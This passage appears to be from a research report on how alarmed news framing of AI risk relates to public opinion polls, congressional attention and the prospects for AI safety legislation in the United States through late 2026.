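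| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42* | +0.11* |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. Only the May result (−0.42) supports the distraction argument, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051), and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. A calculation from the published p-value rules out a June fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale. In every group, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and AI as more capable of causing them.

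This is good evidence that reading a few extinction headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job loss. It is weaker evidence about distraction in institutions. Participants could rate every danger highly, but a front page has room for only a few stories and a legislature has time for only a few bills. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. A corpus can settle part of that question. If distraction happens in newsrooms, the number of articles on present harms, not just their share, should fall when extinction coverage surges.

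### Who delivers the message

People usually hear a warning about AI from an identifiable speaker, and they may respond to the speaker more than to the warning. Suppose 60 percent of people support regulation after reading a warning from a politician of their own party, and 50 percent do after reading the same warning from a politician of the other party. An experiment that always names the same politician would mix this 10-point source effect with the effect of the message.

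*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) combines an analysis of American media coverage and elite communication about AI with a preregistered experiment in a representative American survey. The experiment randomly varied the content and source of messages, then measured support for policies regulating AI through stated attitudes and tasks closer to real behaviour. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models. None concerned loss of control or extinction, so the design would need new messages to show how people respond to those warnings.

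Their design is also a reason for a corpus to record each speaker's party as well as employer. If only one party's politicians warn about AI, more alarmed framing could persuade that party's voters and put off the other's, and the national average might hardly change.

### Concern, policy support and willingness to act

A person can worry about AI without wanting a new law, or want one without doing anything to bring it about. Polls mostly measure concern and policy support, and expressing support takes little effort. Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations* describes a British poll from late 2025 in which 89 percent of 1,928 adults agreed that AI products should not be rolled out until they are proved safe, "even if this slows things down". The drawback in that question is vague, and people tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them. A more demanding question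 would make respondents choose between two policies, with the drawbacks of each stated.

People who worry about AI also don't necessarily want to stop it. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a report on a poll from September 2026, Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it. Under the codebook, a call for a halt counts as alarmed, while a call for a slowdown through testing requirements would count as pragmatic. Asking only whether people were worried would miss that difference.

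In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults to see which arguments about AI move people from concern to action. By the Lab's own account, in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), it tested 11 arguments, including environmental damage, job losses, surveillance and human extinction. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental damage scored highest at 100, job loss scored 58 and extinction scored lowest at 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act.

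The Lab's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, included a plan to measure both people's intentions and real actions such as signing a petition, which is a better test than measuring intentions alone. In the trial, more than a quarter of participants signed a petition for AI regulation. The Lab wanted to help AI safety campaigners choose their messages, so it had no obvious reason to want the extinction argument to do badly. But it also studies the climate movement and takes money from the Climate Emergency Fund, and some of its supporters may have welcomed the success of the environmental argument.

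The top and bottom of the ranking of the 11 arguments are more certain than the order in between. If the Lab divided participants evenly, each argument had about 300 readers, and a difference in petition signing between two arguments would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The Lab also found that people who felt angry were more willing to act, but the trial randomised only the arguments, and people inclined to protest may also be quicker to get angry.

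*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a message test with 1,063 respondents in which jobs and children were the strongest themes and existential risk was the weakest. The paper comes from advocates who argue that campaigns should talk about concrete harms, so it isn't a neutral source, but its result on extinction agrees with the Lab's. Its result on jobs does not, since jobs did middlingly in the Lab's test.

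Perhaps extinction does so badly because the texts about it were abstract. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a 2023 experiment in which the most compelling story had an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was set in the future and entirely hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. People can evidently respond to a speculative danger if it has a victim they can picture. To separate the effect of the danger from the effect of the storytelling, a researcher would have to test a vivid and a dry version of each argument.

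Another possibility is that people can see what to do about a local harm. A resident can speak against a data centre at a planning meeting, but has no comparable way to object to superintelligence. The Lab's account cites a poll in which 71 percent of respondents opposed a data centre in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant there.

These results are compatible with those of Hoes and Gilardi, because extinction headlines can make people rate the danger higher and still leave them less willing to act than an article about water use would. Both sets of experiments predate September 2026, when warnings came from more prominent people and reached far more of the public.

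### How wording moves the level

Polls on AI danger give very different figures, even when they come from the same year or the same people. *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, in which 72 percent of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in everyday life. In the same survey, 22 percent thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. These answers are compatible, because many people don't worry day to day about something that might happen decades from now.

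Several headline figures appeared in autumn 2026. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives one, and Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) gives another, from Quinnipiac University. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) gives figures on the speed of development, as does Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), which cites the AP-NORC Center.

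| Subject of the question | Published | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI within 50 years | 2023 | *Effective AI Outreach* | 22% think it at least moderately likely |
| AI ending humanity | September 2026 | Common Dreams | 63% fear it could |
| Future AI threatening human survival | September 2026 | Roser | 73% somewhat or very concerned |
| AI moving too fast | September 2026 | Gold | Half of voters agree |
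| AI developing too fast | October 2026 | Scripps News | 64% of adults agree |

The first and third rows measure different things, since the 2023 question was about how likely extinction is and the 2026 question was about how concerned people are. Someone who puts the chance at 5 percent could reasonably answer "unlikely" to one and "very concerned" to the other. A chart joining the two rows would wrongly suggest that fear of extinction had more than tripled in three years. Differences between polls could also help explain the apparent 14-point rise in three weeks between the last two rows, just after the surge of coverage. One poll surveyed voters and the other all adults, and the questions came from different pollsters. The 10-point gap between the two September polls on human survival shows how much such differences can matter.

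The answers a survey offers matter as much as the question it asks. Roser compared five American surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one, but the shares varied, partly because some surveys offer a middle answer. In Pew's survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. If Pew removed that answer, the concerned share would rise without anyone changing their mind, to about 70 percent if the middle group split evenly and about 84 percent if it split in the same proportion as everyone else.

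Rankings have a similar weakness, because a fear can climb a list when the others fade. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports on Chapman University's annual survey of fears, in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism. AI has climbed this list, but the share of people who fear it is the better figure to follow from year to year.

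GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?* adds that support for AI depends heavily on the task it performs, so even changing the example in a survey question can change the result. The review also draws on AI SHARE, an online hub for survey research on AI. Researchers can use such a collection to find and reuse wording that already has several years of answers, instead of writing a new question.

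### What identically worded polls show

Pew has asked Americans the same question about the growing use of AI in daily life since before ChatGPT existed. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. It was 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025, and Roser gives the latest figure as 52 percent.

The 2023 jump in concern fits the rise in danger-related frames that Ryazanov and colleagues found. The news may have caused the worry, but ChatGPT could also have caused both the worry and the coverage, because millions of people were trying it. Since 2023, extinction has become a leading story while general concern about AI has stayed level. But Pew asks the question only about once a year, so its data can't show whether concern jumped in September 2026 and fell back.

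A question about daily life may also miss a change in fear of extinction. In YouGov's polls, that fear rose among liberals but not among conservatives. If news coverage caused the rise, it affected only part of the audience, perhaps because liberals saw different coverage or trusted the people issuing the warnings more. To test whether coverage was the cause, a researcher would need to link each respondent to the outlets they use, as Dubèl and colleagues did, and ask the same extinction question before and after a surge in coverage.

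## What the measurements say about whether safety policy can pass

General concern about AI among Americans has stayed level since 2023, but by September 2026 senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill. Legislators can act without a shift in public opinion, or ignore one that occurs. To forecast whether a safety policy will pass, a researcher needs evidence about legislators, lobbyists and the rules they work under, and a text corpus contains only some of that evidence.

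### The parts of political feasibility

Political feasibility is the chance that a government can adopt a policy and keep it in force under existing institutions and interests. It has five main parts, and text provides strong evidence about only one of them, agenda access.

| Part | Question | What text can show |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda access | Do legislators take up the policy at all? | A lot, because speeches, hearings and bills are texts |
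| Majority support | Would enough voters and legislators back it? | Little, because many legislators say nothing and statements aren't votes |
| Intensity | Do supporters care enough to reward or punish legislators? | Some, though a loud group can look like a large one |
| Organised opposition | Who would spend money and effort to stop it? | Some, from testimony and lobbying disclosures but not private meetings |
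| Veto points | Which offices can block it? | Often what the office-holders intend, but not what powers they have |

A popular policy can fail if its supporters don't care enough about it. Suppose 70 percent of voters mildly favour compulsory testing of AI models and 30 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 20 percent of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a legislator who backs testing gains the votes of 1.4 percent of the electorate and loses those of 6 percent.

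A bill has to get past every veto point to become law. Most US legislation needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, as Solender notes in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). It also needs a majority in the House and, in practice, the president's signature. Suppose a bill has a 40 percent chance of reaching a vote, then a 50 percent chance in the House, a 30 percent chance in the Senate and a 50 percent chance of a signature. Its overall chance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3 percent. If alarmed coverage doubles the chance of a vote and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to only 6 percent.

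### Testing whether one series leads another

A researcher who wants to know whether coverage moves legislators can start with two weekly series: alarmed articles, and speeches in Congress about AI danger. Vector autoregression predicts each series from the recent past of both. With one week of memory, the software might estimate these equations (the numbers are invented):

speeches this week = 2 + 0.5 × speeches last week + 0.1 × articles last week + error

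articles this week = 20 + 0.6 × articles last week + 0 × speeches last week + error

Left alone, the series settle at 50 articles and 14 speeches a week. The 0.1 means that ten extra articles in one week go with one extra speech in the next. The zero means that speeches don't help to predict later coverage. Now suppose an AI accident adds 20 articles in a single week:

| Weeks after the accident | Extra articles | Extra speeches |
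|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Researchers call this an impulse response. The extra speeches peak in the second week and eventually total 10, because the coverage persists and speeches lead to more speeches.

Granger causality is a test of whether the past of one series improves predictions of another. The researcher fits the first equation with and without last week's articles and compares the squared prediction errors. If 103 weeks of data give a total squared error of 500 without the articles and 450 with them, the test statistic is:

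(500 − 450) / (450 / (103 − 3)) = 11.1

The 3 is the number of terms in the full equation. Anything above about 3.9 is significant, so alarmed articles "Granger-cause" speeches.

The test's name is misleading, because it measures whether coverage predicts speeches rather than whether it causes them. If reporters cover an accident the same day and legislators respond a week later, the articles will predict the speeches even if every legislator learned of the accident from a private briefing. Coverage can also rise before the event that caused it, as when reporters preview a scheduled committee hearing. Changes in labelling accuracy can also make one falsely appear to lead the other, for example when the software suddenly detects more alarm.

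### Whether the public leads Congress on AI

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) applied these methods to American debate about AI from January 2017 to December 2019. The data were 4,895,518 public tweets with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. A dictionary assigned texts to three frames, and one text could have several. The innovation frame covers growth and productivity, competition covers rivalry with other countries, and ethics covers subjects such as bias, accountability, human rights and safety.

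The first analysis asked whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. The table shows what went with a rise of one standard deviation in public tweets:

| Frame | Extra tweets from Congress that week | Rise over the usual level | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets about AI | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
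| Competition | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

In the opposite direction, a similar rise in tweets from Congress was associated with only 2.4 percent more public tweets. Same-week figures can't show whose attention changed first, so Schiff also ran a vector autoregression on the public, Congress and the newspaper, using data from the previous two weeks. Public attention again predicted attention in Congress, overall and for innovation, but not for ethics or competition. It accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI. The newspaper's influence was smaller and of borderline statistical significance.

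This suggests that public attention can help put AI on the agenda. Schiff contrasts the result with an earlier study of 100 policy topics, which found that the general public did not lead Congress. The size of the effect is less certain. The percentages are based on a usual rate of 6.66 congressional tweets about AI a week, but 1,477 tweets over three years average about 9.4 a week. At that rate, the overall rise would be about 16 percent instead of 22.4 percent.

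Schiff concludes that the public has no special role in drawing attention to the ethics of AI. But the evidence for a difference between the ethics and innovation frames is weak. The published p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.35 tweets on the ethics estimate, so the true effect could be zero or larger than the estimate for innovation. The study has too few tweets from Congress to distinguish these possibilities.

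The trends are more informative. The share of Congress's tweets about AI that discussed ethics rose from almost none to about half, while the same share of the public's tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress must have picked up much of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public, perhaps experts and campaign groups.

People who add "#AI" to their tweets also aren't typical of the public. They probably include many technology enthusiasts and few of the people a biased algorithm might harm. The models don't account for outside events that could have influenced everyone at once, and Schiff warns against reading the results as causal. The biggest gap for AI risk is that the ethics frame combines safety with bias and transparency, so the study can't show whether alarm about extinction influences Congress. It also ends three years before ChatGPT.

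### What members of Congress say about advanced AI

An informal 2026 survey compared how members of Congress view AI with a measure of their ideology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used web search to collect each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member takes artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much existential risk concerns them, and how far competition with China drives their position.

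Roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously, with no clear split between the parties. The members most concerned about existential risk were mainly Democrats. Claude found no substantial quotes about AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

The published list has 21 names: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. But people who take AGI seriously don't necessarily support safety policy. According to the survey, seven of the 21, six of them Republicans, worry mainly about losing a race to China, which is a reason to speed up AI development.

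The survey cost about $300 and is a useful source of quotations, but it is a weak measurement. Nobody hand-coded a sample, so the only check on the scores' accuracy is the author's spot checks. Some entries are based on thin evidence. Representative Eric Burlison is on the list for calling AI one of the century's most consequential technological changes, which someone could say without believing in AGI. Representative Dan Crenshaw's entry is based on a 2023 podcast appearance. The survey combines statements from different years into one snapshot, so it can't show a trend. The 151 members without quotes may be indifferent, cautious or hard to search for.

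The list is also of little use for identifying who can advance a bill. It includes Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, who have sponsored AI safety bills. But it omits Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, who were leading the Senate's safety talks in September 2026, and John Thune, the majority leader, who largely controls what the Senate votes on.

Hearings show more of how legislators reason. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped statements into themes and found three beliefs that industry witnesses expressed and senators took up: AI will bring enormous benefits, its development is inevitable, and American companies must lead that development in line with American values.

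The belief in inevitability bears most directly on feasibility. Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but said of experts' calls for a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". A coder would probably label a senator pragmatic for calling the danger grave and proposing ordinary rules. But some senators may propose ordinary rules because they think nothing stronger can pass. Framing can therefore reflect perceived feasibility as well as influence it, and a sudden rise in calls for a pause might mean only that legislators now think a pause has a chance of passing.

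Leach chose quotations to illustrate each belief but doesn't report how often each belief occurred or whether a second coder agreed. The paper is openly critical of the industry, and its figures for industry influence conflict. It reports that ten of 16 participants (63 percent) represented industry, but elsewhere it reports 21 witnesses, which would lower the share to 48 percent. Even at 48 percent, industry had good access to the agenda, since committees choose whom to invite.

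### Promises, bills and laws

Headlines about "action on AI" cover measures that differ widely in force. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment loses some reputation. A bill that has only been introduced binds nobody. An executive order directs government agencies, and the next president can revoke it. A statute binds the people it names until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, but its duties may begin years later.

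California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two binding laws, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, shortly before mid-September 2026, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models by January 2028. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither contains the "kill switch" requirement of a bill that Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

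News reports don't always make clear whether a bill has been introduced or only announced. Common Dreams wrote in September 2026 that Representative Greg Casar had teamed up with Sanders the week before to introduce a ban on superintelligence, but the same article quotes Sanders promising to introduce such a bill "soon". A coder should check each proposal's status in the congressional record and count announced bills separately from introduced ones.

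### Spring 2023 and its aftermath

Blumenthal's subcommittee held its first AI hearing in the spring of 2023, the same spring that the pause letter and the extinction statement came out. Five months after the statement, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which told agencies to write standards and guidance and required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government.

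AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. Donald Trump revoked it on returning to office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Congress passed no comprehensive AI safety law in the meantime. The warnings of 2023 may well have helped to get AI onto the agenda, and executive action followed, but the policy depended on the presidency, so a new president could end it.

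In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, the largest Senate majority on AI regulation (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, 2026). A majority that large must have included senators with very different views of AI danger. It came from an argument other than extinction, so a study that tracked only talk of extinction would have given little warning of it. The vote did not settle whether states could regulate AI. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises a later proposal to override those laws by statute, which was not in force when AGORA collected it in July 2026.

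### September to December 2026

On 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were negotiating the bill, and LaCasse cites people with knowledge of the talks who said the resignation was the main motive. OpenAI was also urging congressional offices to pass safety legislation.

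The draft would have placed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

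Several other proposals were in circulation that month. The last column shows how a coder would probably label the remedy:

| Sponsors | Main provision | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems | Pragmatic |
| Obernolte and Trahan | Broad federal regulation of AI | Pragmatic |
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune (draft) | Duty of care and power to block unsafe models | Pragmatic, but close to a ban |
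| Lieu and Moran | Human-activated "kill switch" | Alarmed, because it includes emergency powers |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban on superintelligence and a pause in AI development | Alarmed |

The emergency power in the Lieu–Moran bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. The table also shows why support for "AI legislation" is too vague to measure. For example, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have suspended state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI.

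The people who could block a bill had meanwhile made their positions clear. On 13 September the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation. The next day Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX". Solender reported that Johnson planned no action before a six-week recess that would last until after the November election. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

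By 16 September the window for action before the election was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026). On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill, as reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz, who had called the risk "scary as hell", chairs the committee responsible for the bill and said he was frustrated by the delay. Any committee vote would have to wait for the session between the election and the new Congress. The bill went from imminent to stalled in 19 days, in the same month that the risk of extinction was the lead story on the evening news.

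On the day the talks stalled, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The one-page document promises four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as only a start, while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

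In December the White House set a deadline for the Accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The deadline makes the promise easier to check, and a later law could make the same audits compulsory. But a company that misses the deadline will not have broken any law.

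Also on 29 September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Counts of the term in government documents will rise enormously from that date, even if officials take superhuman machines no more seriously than before.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Opponents of new rules accuse AI companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to benefit themselves. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*.

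The mechanism is plausible, since a $5 million audit would ruin a start-up with $5 million in revenue but be trivial for a company with $50 billion. But Trump raised nearly the opposite objection in his September post, saying that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Which objection is right about a particular bill depends on whether the bill exempts small developers and who writes its standards.

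People who want stricter rules also worry about industry influence. In an open letter of 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards, arguing that companies can't be trusted to write their own (ARI, 2026). They also asked for compulsory independent audits and opposed weakening stronger state laws. A search for complaints about industry-written rules would therefore find complaints from people who want no new law as well as from people who want a tougher one, so the codebook needs to record the remedy each person wants along with the complaint.

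Industry support has mixed effects on a bill's chances. It removes some organised opposition, but it also gives the remaining opponents an argument.

### Activity and commitment in the states

State legislatures have introduced far more AI bills than Congress, but many of the state bills would not regulate AI. Langehennig and Roney (2026), in *Regulate, Promote, or Study?*, searched about 1.45 million state bills and found 3,124 that were clearly about AI. A language model then sorted these by what they would do, and people checked its work. It classed 61.7 percent as regulatory and one in four as purely procedural, meaning they would set up task forces, studies or reports. Most of the rest would promote AI.

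If a state introduces four regulatory bills one year, then the same four plus four bills to create study commissions the next, the bill count doubles while the amount of proposed regulation stays the same. A study commission can lead to a law, but it can also let legislators respond to alarm without committing to regulation. Even the regulatory bills may have little to do with extinction, since they include many kinds of AI rules, such as bans on deepfakes.

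Denford and colleagues compared 385 AI bills from the 2025 state sessions with each state's politics, income and age structure to find which combinations of these conditions went with introducing many or few bills. States with younger populations and Democratic-leaning voters were among the most active, as were high-income states with Democratic governors. Republican-leaning, older and poorer states tended to introduce fewer bills. The researchers infer that a lack of money and expertise holds back some states and opposition to regulation holds back others.

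The study examined the introduction of bills, not their passage, and didn't test news coverage. Still, its findings are a reason for caution about how much framing affects policy. Income, age and party loyalty change slowly, so if they largely determine what a state does, one month of alarming headlines will not change much. These factors could also make comparisons between states misleading. If Democratic-leaning states have both more alarming news coverage and more AI laws, the two will be correlated even if the coverage influences nobody. Following each state over time would reduce that problem.

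### Whether a framing shift is a policy opening

The best argument for treating a shift in framing as an opening for policy comes from the Multiple Streams Framework, which *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) applies to AI. The framework distinguishes between recognizing problems, developing solutions, and politics, which includes the public mood and who is in power. A policy has its best chance when advocates can bring the three together, and such moments may be short. Alarmed coverage can turn a condition that legislators tolerated into a problem they feel they must address.

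September 2026 fits the first part of that account. The Senate talks gained momentum within days of the resignation, and older proposals such as the kill switch bill drew new attention. Solender points out that the parties now cooperate most often in response to crises, and cites the large infrastructure and gun safety laws that followed the pandemic and the Capitol attack of January 2021. These examples are selective, since they leave out the crises after which Congress did nothing. But a window can still affect policy after news coverage declines. House Democrats, for example, were planning a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, for the next Congress if they won the House.

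The case against safety policy passing is that talk has repeatedly gone further than policy. In the 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 that Schiff studied, broad statements about ethics were common but often led to no specific proposal. Schiff suggests that some remedies looked technically impractical or clashed with accepted values, and that agencies fell back on their usual methods. In 2023 the main federal response was an order that the next president could cancel, and in September 2026 it was a voluntary pact.

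Alarm can also produce a law that safety advocates don't want. A bill that replaces strict state laws with weak federal duties would count as AI safety legislation but could leave companies with fewer obligations. Voluntary promises may have a similar effect if they lead legislators to think the problem is under control.

On this evidence, a rise in alarmed framing is a fair sign that legislators will discuss AI danger, but it is only weak evidence that they will pass a binding law. The arguments for a policy opening mostly concern getting the issue onto the agenda, while the obstacles in both episodes came at the veto points, where a law can be blocked. Two episodes are too few to estimate how much a shift in framing raises the odds of passage. Framing could also take several years to affect legislation, in which case it would look like it had failed in December 2026.

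### Indicators that would forecast adoption better

Some texts are much more informative about adoption than general news coverage. A researcher could track the following for each proposal:

- The stated positions of the few people who can block it, such as the president, the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the committee chairs. In September 2026 Johnson's and Trump's statements were a better guide to the next two weeks than the volume of coverage.
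- The number of sponsors from each party, especially on the responsible committee, and how far the known supporters are from 60 votes in the Senate.
- Its progress from announcement to introduction, committee vote and floor vote, with the date of each.
- The text itself: whom it binds, what they must do, who enforces it, what the penalty is and when it begins. Comparing successive drafts shows whether negotiators are weakening it.
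- The share of legislators' statements on AI danger that back a named bill, since "something must be done" commits the speaker to very little.
- Lobbying disclosures and campaign spending by opponents, which indicate how costly a vote for the bill would be.
- Any larger bill to which legislators could attach it, such as a budget that Congress has to pass.

None of these is worth much until researchers have tested it on past bills. A simple way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Suppose 3 of 100 AI bills pass. Someone who gives every bill a 3 percent chance gets an average score of 0.029, while someone who gives every bill a 20 percent chance because the headlines are alarming gets 0.058. A measure of framing belongs in the forecast only if adding it improves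 the score on bills not used to build the model.

Congress considers too few major AI bills to test whether alarmed framing helps predict which ones pass, but the 50 state legislatures have considered thousands of AI bills. Party control differs among the states, and many have their own newspapers. A researcher could measure alarmed framing in each state's press before its legislature met, record which binding rules passed, and check whether framing improved a forecast that already included party control, income and the bill's sponsors.
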